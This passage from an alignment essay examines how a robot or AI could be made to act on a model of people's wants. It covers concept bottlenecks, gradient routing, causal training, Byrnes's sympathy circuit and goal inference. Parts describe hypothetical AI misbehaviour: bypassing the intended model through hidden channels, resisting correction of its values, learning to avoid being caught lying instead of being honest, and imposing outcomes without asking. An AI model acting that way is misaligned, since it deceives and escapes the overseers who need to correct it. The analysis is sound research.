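A large correction also has to be detailed. The strength of her craving depends on the time of day, her company and how badly dinner went, and a network that captures all this contains a second model of her. The robot's predictions would still include the hand-written part, but it would have little effect on them. A stronger limit on the correction would keep the second model small but make the predictions worse. Yin and colleagues applied the method only to physical systems. The hybrid model of how people learn from rewards uses networks inside the theory instead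 of adding a penalised correction to it.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck tries to block the bypass by leaving no other route. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification tasks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The first network, $g$, turns an input $x$ into estimates $\hat c$ of named concepts. The second, $f$, takes only those estimates as input and produces the final answer $\hat y$. In the kitchen example, $x$ would be the camera image, and the concepts might include "injured", "looking at the pan" and "carrying something". The robot would have to predict the cook's next move from those estimates alone.

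*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train such a system. Developers can train the two networks independently, giving the second network the true concept labels. They can train them sequentially, giving the second network the first one's estimates. Or they can train both together, balancing errors about the concepts against errors in the final answer. All three methods require people to label examples first. People can usually label whether the cook is injured, but they can't label what she wants without the assumptions that the supplied model was meant to provide.

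Even with good labels, the estimates can carry more than their names suggest. Suppose the cook is injured in two scenes and is about to step left in one and right in the other. The first network gives "injured" the value 0.92 in one scene and 0.97 in the other. Both values mean yes, but the second network can learn that 0.92 goes with a step to the left. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures such leakage as

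$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer $y$, and $c$ is the plain yes-or-no concept. If left and right are equally likely for an injured cook, the plain concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The number 0.92 or 0.97 removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training can cause leakage by rewarding the first network for passing on hidden information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the first network is trained only to predict the concepts. The first network's confidence in each concept depends on other features of the input, and the second network can exploit that. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the general problem that training a representation to contain a concept does not stop it from containing other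 things as well.

Developers can prevent this by rounding every estimate to yes or no before the second network receives it. That works best when the named concepts cover everything relevant to the task. But the kitchen robot also needs the cook's exact position and speed, which yes-or-no values can't express. If the programmers allow numerical concepts, each number can carry hidden information. The well-being score $u$ is an obvious place for it, since the third decimal could encode the cook's next step while hardly affecting the reward.

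Some designs go further and also give the second network an unrestricted summary of the input, $\psi(x)$, so that it computes $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such routes bypasses or side channels and lists work by Havasi and colleagues in 2022 among the examples. It notes that these routes can carry information about both the task and the other concepts. In the kitchen robot, such a channel would let in the second model that the bottleneck was supposed to exclude.

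*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs. The first score in the table measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. The second measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
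| Concept embeddings (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

*Measuring What Matters* explains that the energy-based design, which looks best, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts are clean because the answer doesn't depend on them. A kitchen robot could score equally well with an accurate, neatly labelled model of the cook that had no effect on its predictions. The comparison used only one training run of each design, so the differences among the other three may not be reliable.

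Detecting leakage is also difficult. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that its measurements depended on the kind of program trained to find the hidden information. A low score may therefore mean only that the program couldn't find that information. The paper's main tests used synthetic data. None of these studies measured leakage in a model of what people want or how they choose.

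### Choosing where a network learns about people

*Gradient routing* controls how a network learns instead of how information flows through it. A network learns using gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. Weights update as usual where the mask is 1 and stay unchanged where it is 0. Developers can thus confine what the network learns from chosen data to a chosen region of the network.

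The kitchen programmers could use this to keep the supplied model in one region of the robot's network. They might first train that region to imitate the model. Whenever the robot's human detector fired, a mask would then restrict further learning to that region. Improvements in the robot's understanding of people would accumulate there instead of forming a separate model elsewhere.

This arrangement has several gaps. If the detector misses the toddler behind the sofa, other regions will learn from his noises. They will also learn about the cook when she isn't there, from traces such as wet footprints and a lit stove. The mask restricts only learning, so the other regions still take part in every prediction, and patterns they learned from a cat or a rolling orange may help to predict a person. The human-model region would start with variables such as "wants" in known positions, but nothing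 would keep them there as it learned. *Gradient Routing* describes routing by words, documents or other labels, and does not involve a hand-written model of people.

### Training a network to follow a causal model

A network can predict well without using an input that its designers consider essential. In Holtman's example, the function $L$ should predict what happens next from the state of the world and the agent's action. But the state includes the agent's own computer, which determines the action, so $L$ could infer the action from the computer and ignore the action it receives as input. It would then fit every past observation but fail when the planner used it to predict the results of a different action. Holtman suggests that a preference for compact functions will usually prevent this, especially if the agent sometimes acts at random.

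Interchange intervention training applies a similar test inside the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes its aim as training a network so that its internal workings realise a given causal model. The developers choose which part of the network will stand for each variable in the causal model. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then run the base again with one part's activity replaced by its activity from the source run. The network's output should change exactly as the causal model's output does when they make the same replacement to the corresponding variable. If it doesn't, training adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch.

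The supplied model of the cook might contain the variables "what she sees" and "what she wants", which together determine what she does. She is looking at a hot pan beside her hand in the base scene and at her phone in the source scene. The developers copy the activity for "what she sees" from the source into the base. The supplied model now predicts that she will touch the pan. A network that had bypassed the supplied model would keep predicting that she will avoid it, because its second model still represents her as looking at the pan. Training would penalise this error, so the method directly discourages bypassing the supplied model.

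The total error is the ordinary prediction error plus a weight $\lambda$ times the error on these swaps, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}.$$

The two terms conflict wherever the supplied model is wrong. When the base and the source are the same scene, the swap changes nothing, so the network's ordinary prediction has to match the supplied model's. With $\lambda = 1$ and the usual measures of error, the network minimizes its total error by predicting that the cook will smoke 53 per cent of the time, halfway between the 27 per cent that noisy rationality predicts and the true rate of 80 per cent. With $\lambda = 9$, the best prediction is 32 per cent. Making the robot follow the supplied model more closely therefore makes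 it worse at predicting her.

The causal model could specify only that what the human sees and wants determines what she does, and leave the network to learn the exact rule. That would remove much of the conflict. But the part of the model meant to represent her wants might then represent their opposite, combined with a learned rule that she acts against whatever that part contains. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour would be consistent with either version.

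*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states that the causal model is a correct higher-level description of the network if the network passes every possible swap. Passing a finite set of training swaps gives weaker assurance. The study used the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. Of these tests, it comes closest to using a hand-written model of a human being, but the model describes how the body handles sugar and doesn't include a person's wants, beliefs or choices. The study also warns that results depend on which part of the network the developers assign to each variable.

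### Checking that the network follows the model

Developers can use the same swaps after training to test whether a network already follows a particular algorithm. The test requires an alignment map, which translates between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any neural network matches any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

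This is roughly because a powerful enough translation can do the algorithm's work itself. It could recover the whole kitchen scene from the robot's activity, run the supplied model of the cook on it, and then choose activity that makes the robot give the same answer. The robot would then pass the test for following the supplied model even if it had completely bypassed that model.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can add and rescale activity but can't do complicated calculations. They assume that networks represent concepts linearly. If the robot represents what the cook sees in a more complicated way, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Programmers who use interchange intervention training are in a better position, because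 they can settle on a simple map before training and make the network conform to it, so they can't rescue a failed test by searching for a more complicated map afterwards.

The swaps would also have to cover the robot's plans, because a network could pass every test on its predictions of the cook's movements while the value function used other patterns to evaluate plans. The programmers could therefore swap her state of health too, replacing the activity for "unhurt" with the activity for "burned". If the supplied model counted this as a loss of 40, the plan's score should fall by $40w$. If it didn't fall, the robot would not be using the supplied model to decide how much her injury mattered.

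## Attaching concern to a concept of people that the agent has learned

All of these methods try to keep a robot using the programmers' description of people even when it could predict better without that description. The programmers could instead let the robot learn its own model of people and attach its motivation to that, so there would be no supplied model to bypass. But the learned model would have no part labeled "human" for their reward code to refer to, so they would need another way to tell the robot which of its learned patterns to care about.

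The approaches below differ in how they pick out those patterns and in how much the programmers still have to write.

| Approach | What the programmers write | What picks out the learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Copy human social drives | Detectors for people, some inner states, and a rule that turns other people's feelings into reward | The agent's own feelings |
| Find the concept and give it value | A search procedure and a value | Words heard in videos, or a mathematical test for goals |
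| Make the agent represent others as it represents itself | A training penalty and a reward for the agent's own welfare | Resemblance between itself and others |

### A circuit for sympathy

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that people's own feelings label their concepts of feelings. When a child burns his hand, an innate pain signal is active at the same time as a learned pattern for what pain is like, so a predictor in his brain can learn to link the two. The brain then needs a way to use that link when somebody else is in pain.

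Suppose the cook's brother sees her burn her hand. In Byrnes's account, the following happens in about a second:

1. Innate detectors for faces and voices switch on the "thinking of a conspecific" flag and turn his eyes and thoughts to her. If he went on daydreaming about football, his brain might learn to connect football with distress.
2. The flag briefly stops him from attending to his own body. His learned patterns for feelings normally have to match his body's state. Without that constraint, they settle into whatever fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about his sister, so his pattern for pain becomes active.
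3. A predictor responds to this pattern with a displeasure signal, as it learned to do when he was in pain himself. It learns only while he attends to his own body, so the lack of a burn on his own hand doesn't correct it.
4. An innate circuit combines the two signals. Displeasure while the flag is on means that someone else feels bad.
5. The circuit gives him a reward or a penalty. Its sign depends on whether he sees her as a friend or an enemy, and its size on how much the encounter matters to him.

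Leaving out many details, the last two steps amount to

$$r = c \cdot f \cdot a \cdot \hat p.$$

Here $c$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p$ is the pleasure the other person seems to feel. The setting $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $a$ is the observer's arousal, which reflects how high the stakes feel. If $\hat p$ is −8, $f$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1, the brother receives a penalty of 4, which gives him a reason to help. If he hated her and $f$ were −0.5, he would receive a reward of 4 for the same burn.

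The sympathy circuit needs to separate how a situation feels to the observer from how it feels to the other person. Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor works from what the employee sees and learns to predict his own stress when Zoe arrives. A second predictor, the only one of the two that feeds the sympathy circuit, works from his patterns for feelings and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

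The circuit can respond directly only to feelings. If the brother imagines that his sister is looking at a saxophone, the innate part of his brain cannot respond, because it has signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps but no concept of saxophones. A robot built this way would care first about how the cook seems to feel. Her plans and beliefs would matter to it only through what it learned later, so the worry about forced bliss applies to this design.

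Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want approval. When Zoe makes eye contact with an employee, her face triggers his circuit while she is thinking about him. If this happens often, he learns to want her to feel good about him in particular. *Social drives 1* separates "Sympathy Reward", which comes from a friend's pleasure in general, from "Approval Reward", which comes from a friend's pleasure when the friend is thinking about oneself. A person who hardly notices voices across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would end up wanting approval more than other people's happiness. By the same reasoning, a robot that met people only when they were giving it instructions might learn to seek praise more than to help.

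### Evidence for the circuit

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls the circuit itself speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells would carry the friend-or-enemy signal, and to explain how the brain sets it, he relies mostly on other instincts that he doesn't specify. The proposal is still a preprint, with a third version posted in May 2026. The writer of the Asterisk article agrees with Byrnes that neuroscience of this kind will produce some of the most relevant insights for alignment, but doesn't test the circuit.

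Animal experiments are suggestive at best. Byrnes cites a study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a second in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he points out a much simpler possible mechanism. If happy rats squeak in a certain way, an innate reward for hearing that squeak could explain both results.

A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned the friend-or-enemy setting. People can feel threatened when a close friend outperforms them at something they care about, and they can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. A single number for each person doesn't easily produce either reaction. Byrnes could reply that the number changes from moment to moment, but unless he says what changes it, that explanation could fit almost any behaviour.

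Engineers could build the circuit even if the human brain has nothing like it. But Byrnes argues for copying social drives because people sometimes turn out kind, so a sufficiently similar AI might too. If people come to care in some other way, their kindness isn't evidence that the circuit would work in a robot.

### Learning not to care

Because the circuit makes other people's suffering unpleasant, it also gives people a reason to avoid thinking about it. Byrnes thinks they can also talk themselves into the other failures of sympathy, for example by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy. He describes people as constantly deciding, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or avoid doing so, partly according to which feels better. Anxiety counteracts this avoidance by pulling their attention back to the problem.

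A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that a learner wouldn't discard a concept just because it sometimes brings unpleasant sympathy. Suppose a security expert knows enough to foresee that an attack will hurt somebody. She could avoid the distress by unlearning her skills, but she would also lose her salary and the enjoyment of her work. This is a good reason to expect her to keep the knowledge, but she can still avoid the distress by thinking about something else.

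A robot could do this without any wish to avoid distress. Byrnes notes that people sometimes attend to someone without triggering the flag, for instance by seeing that person as an automaton. When the kitchen robot plans a route to the shelf, it may be enough to represent the cook as an obstacle moving at half a metre per second. If that representation doesn't switch on the flag, her feelings don't enter the score, and the robot has bypassed its concern for her even though it was never supplied with a human model. A learned world-model can represent the same person in several ways, and the programmers have to make sure that the representation that includes her feelings is active when the robot makes decisions that affect her.

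Byrnes would handle this by making it rewarding to pay attention to people, and by copying the steps that direct a person's attention to someone else's feelings. He says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he can't think of another plausible plan for this part.

### What changes when the agent is not human

Byrnes warns against copying human instincts wholesale. They normally operate in someone with a human body who grows up in a human culture at human speed, and the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AI. He would also leave some out, for example by fixing $f$ at a positive value, which would remove spite and the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make an AI stand up to bullies without spite.

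But leaving out an emotion could damage the labelling. The brother's brain recognises his sister's pain through a pattern that his own pain has labelled. If the robot never feels anger, it has no label for the pattern that represents the sister's anger. The same problem already arises with pain, because a robot has no skin to burn. Byrnes suggests that an AI might need unwelcome emotions at a very low level, or only during training. He tentatively prefers that programmers find and label the emotion patterns themselves.

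He adds that any of these methods would benefit from a detailed account of how human emotions and moods work, which nobody has. A hand-specified human model was meant to include such an account. The programmers would no longer need to predict the cook's actions, but they would still need to know enough about her emotions to tell whether the robot had found the right ones.

The robot would then need suitable experience. Byrnes suggests that an AI could develop sympathy by watching videos of people, but would need live conversation to develop a desire for approval. Its designers could use face recognition to choose whose approval mattered to it, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

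An AI might also have far more power than the people around it. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If that fear is what keeps people honest, it would do little to restrain an AI that had no realistic chance of being caught. But he also worries about getting caught in lies that nobody would mind, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an honest disagreement. He concludes that he mostly cares about being an honest person. He thinks this pride in being honest could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

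Byrnes's best idea for setting it up starts with a drive unrelated to people. Someone who loves wine will tend to admire other wine lovers, and may then take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that disliked being confused might come to admire clear and honest explanation, and then take pride in explaining things honestly. Byrnes isn't sure how the steps connect. He admits he would never have proposed such a convoluted plan without people to study, and he argues with himself over whether that makes the plan terrifying or encouraging.

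### Finding the concept and giving it value

Programmers could skip the drives, look inside the trained robot for its concept of people doing well, and make the robot value that concept. Byrnes, who has sketched a plan of this kind, compares it to a person whose greatest hero tells her that the moon is wonderful. Anything to do with the moon then appeals to her. She gazes at it, collects moon-themed cards, and would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Byrnes says her brain has attached a high value to the concept of the moon, and a plan containing that concept takes on some of its value.

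For an AI, the concept might be human flourishing. The AI would watch many videos while its developers recorded which patterns became active in it when somebody said "human flourishing". After checking what else activated those patterns, the developers would give them a very high value and set the value of everything else to zero, without writing any description of people.

Byrnes prefers the concept of flourishing to one such as "I am being helpful" because an AI can learn about flourishing by watching others. To find the AI's pattern for sincere helpfulness, the developers would have to observe it while it was being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would look the same. He also wants a concept that applies to recognisable situations, and he finds it hard to say what would count as an example of something as abstract as "what humanity would want on reflection".

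He doesn't claim that the plan would lead to a good future, only that he has no strong reason to think it wouldn't. He raises several objections to it himself:

- The developers may pick the wrong pattern. One for a person saying "human flourishing" would also be active at the right moments, and a robot that valued it might play recordings of the phrase all day.
- A robot that values nothing else may be incompetent. Recharging its battery has no value of its own, so the robot would have to work out each time that a flat battery prevents it from helping anyone. Letting useful steps acquire value would solve this, but the robot might then start to pursue them at the expense of people.
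- The timing is delicate. The AI has to be advanced enough to have the concept, but not yet able or willing to resist the change.
- The concept may come apart as the AI learns. In ordinary life, health, pleasure and freedom often go together. An AI that could provide one without the others would have to decide which of them counted as flourishing, and the plan gives the developers no control over that decision.

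Byrnes does not expect such an AI to deceive itself into thinking that people are flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper disc on her ceiling was the moon, because that would be a terrible plan by her present values. A reader replied that people make similar mistakes all the time. For example, they say they value harmony but avoid every argument, which leaves their conflicts unresolved. Both points can be right, because Byrnes's argument assumes the AI already has a good concept of flourishing, and the people in the reader's example had a shallow concept of harmony from the start. By the same argument, an AI that valued a shallow version of flourishing would resist having it corrected.

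The dilemma about when to stop updating also applies here because the developers must either assign the value once or keep reassigning it from new examples.

### Inferring the goals of a person in the world-model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), by three participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a way to find what a person wants without choosing a concept such as flourishing. The proposed AI resembles EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that learns from less data. It first trains a world-model only to predict what it will observe. One program then locates a particular person, the operator, in the world-model and estimates how she would act in any situation. A second program infers what she wants, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted results she would value.

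The inference uses a measure of competence. Let $U$ be a possible goal. The program asks how often someone who acted at random would do at least as well by $U$ as the operator does:

$$g(U) = -\log_2 P(\text{random behaviour does at least as well as hers}).$$

If one random person in 1,024 would do as well, $g$ is 10 bits. The program favours goals that she pursues competently and that take few bits to describe. If $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of $U$, then

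$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(U) - K(U)}.$$

This avoids one of the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Suppose the cook makes 20 yes-or-no choices a day. In 15 of them, about food, sleep and work, she always takes the healthier option. The other five are chances to smoke, and she smokes four times, so she makes 16 healthy choices in total. Someone choosing by coin toss would make at least that many only 0.6 per cent of the time, which gives health a $g$ of 7.4 bits. Its opposite gets almost none, because someone tossing a coin would nearly always make at least four unhealthy choices. The program therefore prefers health to its opposite, although both would take about the same space to describe.

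The program does worse with her smoking habit. She acts on the goal "health, plus cigarettes" 19 times out of 20, which gives a $g$ of 15.6 bits. The program prefers this goal unless adding cigarettes to its description takes more than 8.2 extra bits. After ten such days, the goal's advantage has grown to about 87 bits while its description is no longer than before, so the robot concludes that she wants to smoke.

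The three researchers expected the method to attribute irrational behaviour to limited competence, because adding exceptions would make the goal more complicated. That should be true of scattered mistakes, since each would need its own exception. It isn't true of a regular habit, because a single exception covers the whole habit. The researchers also suggested treating extremely high competence as unlikely, since people are imperfect. But to interpret the cook's behaviour correctly, the program would need to know how good she is at resisting cigarettes, which is the same information as the strength of her craving.

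A reader raised Armstrong and Mindermann's objection in the comments. One of the researchers replied that the preference for competent agents adds the missing assumption, much as Shah and colleagues had assumed that people were close to optimal. So the method does contain a human model, which consists only of the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

Finding the operator is even harder. The method needs a list of the processes in the world-model that might be agents, and nobody knows how to produce such a list from a neural network. Even with a list, the program might find that chess programs, thermostats or evolution pursue simple goals more competently than people do. It would have to exclude these and any dangerous agents that the world-model was simulating. One reader asked why anyone who could do this would still need the formula, since they could just see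 which set of preferences was active when the AI was talking to the operator. One of the researchers answered that the formula measures how well a process achieves goals, so it should work even if the AI represents people in a way that nobody would recognise.

Another reader worried that the planner might treat its estimate of people's wants as fixed. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people would like to spend their lives in a blissful coma. The coma is worth 100 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Imposing the coma then has an expected value of $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$. Asking first and following the answer has an expected value of $0.6 \times 100 = 60$. But if the planner keeps using the old estimate whatever people say, it values a coma they have agreed to at only 20. It therefore values asking at $0.6 \times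 20 = 12$, and imposes the coma without asking. To avoid this, the planner has to predict that an answer would change its estimate.

The researchers tested only a small example with a handful of possible goals, policies and environments. By the end of the project, one of them had come to think the main problem was that learned parts of the system might develop aims of their own, and another had come to doubt that this kind of architecture would lead to human-level AI.

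A further comment again raised the problem of having two models. The reader wanted an AI to model people as they would like to be modelled, and noted that the best model for this may not be the best predictor. The AI might then use one model of the cook to plan and another to interpret her wishes. This would deliberately separate prediction from welfare, but the two models would need to be reliably connected.

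### Making others resemble the self

An agent that already values its own welfare might extend that concern to others if it represented them in the same way as itself. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in this way, because a learned estimate of reward generalises from one's own experiences to similar experiences in others. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He thinks the two kinds of experience aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that have something in common, as when someone likes feta but dislikes tofu.

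A small calculation shows how a first impression of empathy could disappear. Suppose the robot loses 10 points of reward whenever its arm overheats. Two patterns are active at those moments, one for damage and one for its own body, and training gives each a value of −5. The first time the cook burns her hand, only the damage pattern is active, so the robot values her burn at −5 and has some reason to prevent it. But its reward doesn't fall when she is burned. With a simple learning rule that adjusts all the active patterns, the values settle as follows:

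| Pattern | After its own damage only | After seeing hers as well |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | −5 | −3.33 |
| The robot's body | −5 | −6.67 |
| The cook's body | 0 | 3.33 |
| **Total for the robot's damage** | −10 | −10 |
| **Total for the cook's burn** | −5 | 0 |

The robot still recognises the burn as damage, but the pattern for the cook's body cancels the robot's concern. *Social drives 1* makes the general point that a desire lasts only if it reflects a real pattern in the reward.

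Self-other overlap fine-tuning, a method for language models, works against this separation. It trains a network to have similar internal activity whether it is processing something about itself or the same thing about someone else. In the example, shrinking the patterns for the two bodies to a tenth of their strength would make the value function about a hundred times slower to learn the difference. That might preserve the robot's concern for a while, but not indefinitely if training continued. Removing the difference completely would preserve the concern permanently, but the robot would no longer know whose hand to hold under the tap. Ideally, only the planner would be able to tell the cook from the robot, but the planner and the value function usually work from the same patterns.

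Overlap would also make the robot care about the wrong things. Byrnes notes that sympathy can lead people to put others in situations they would like themselves. People share many needs, so this often does little harm. But a robot's needs differ from a person's, so a robot that treated the cook's welfare as its own might keep her cool, dry and close to a power socket.

### Whether language models remove the problem

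The naming problem looks much easier for language models, because they learn about people from text in which people name what they are describing. A developer who wants the pattern for pain can start with the word "pain". One reader of Byrnes's plan pointed to research suggesting that existing models pick up how pleasant or arousing people find pictures and texts, and thought a model could also learn an abstract concept such as human flourishing from text. A second reader considered language models much easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning. On this view, developers don't need to write a human model by hand.

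Identifying the pattern that represents a user's distress in a model would not establish the model's motive, since the model could use that pattern to comfort the user or to manipulate her. The reason for optimism is that a language model learns concepts from text but also learns to continue text as people would, and people often respond to distress with kindness.

Byrnes accepts part of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says imitation gives today's language models nearly all their abilities and doesn't make them ruthless, because the people they imitate aren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. To go that far, an AI would have to choose actions for their results, as agents trained by reinforcement learning do. Such training tends to replace the intended aim with whatever earns the reward, turning "it's bad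 to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Designers would then again have to find a way to make the agent care about people.

Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans, starting with no textbooks, invented writing, science and industry over such periods. To do the same, the models would have to decide repeatedly which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would overwhelm what they had learned from human text.

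A reader objected that people also choose actions for their results, and most of them aren't ruthless. If a model can imitate people's kindness, it might also imitate how they invent things, and go beyond its training data as they did. The reader thought Byrnes was describing a shortcoming of current models, not of imitation itself. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning process in between, at least not well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject.

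The same reader pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. That counts against Byrnes's claim, based partly on papers from 2025, that nearly all the models' abilities come from imitation. But it also means that developers are doing more of the kind of training he is worried about. Developers may end up with agents that choose actions for their results but keep their original, roughly human goals, as optimists hope. Even this reader, who was arguing the optimists' side, expected developers to make such agents ruthless by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

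The reader of Byrnes's plan who thought language models were easier to align also suggested that the human-like character such a model plays might protect its own values. If the character understood its situation, it could try to stay in circumstances where it behaved well and to influence later training to reinforce that behaviour. Byrnes replied that the character might be deceptive. Two stories about a kind woman can be identical for 71 pages, then diverge when one woman turns out to have been pretending, so nobody who had read only those 71 pages could tell which story it was.
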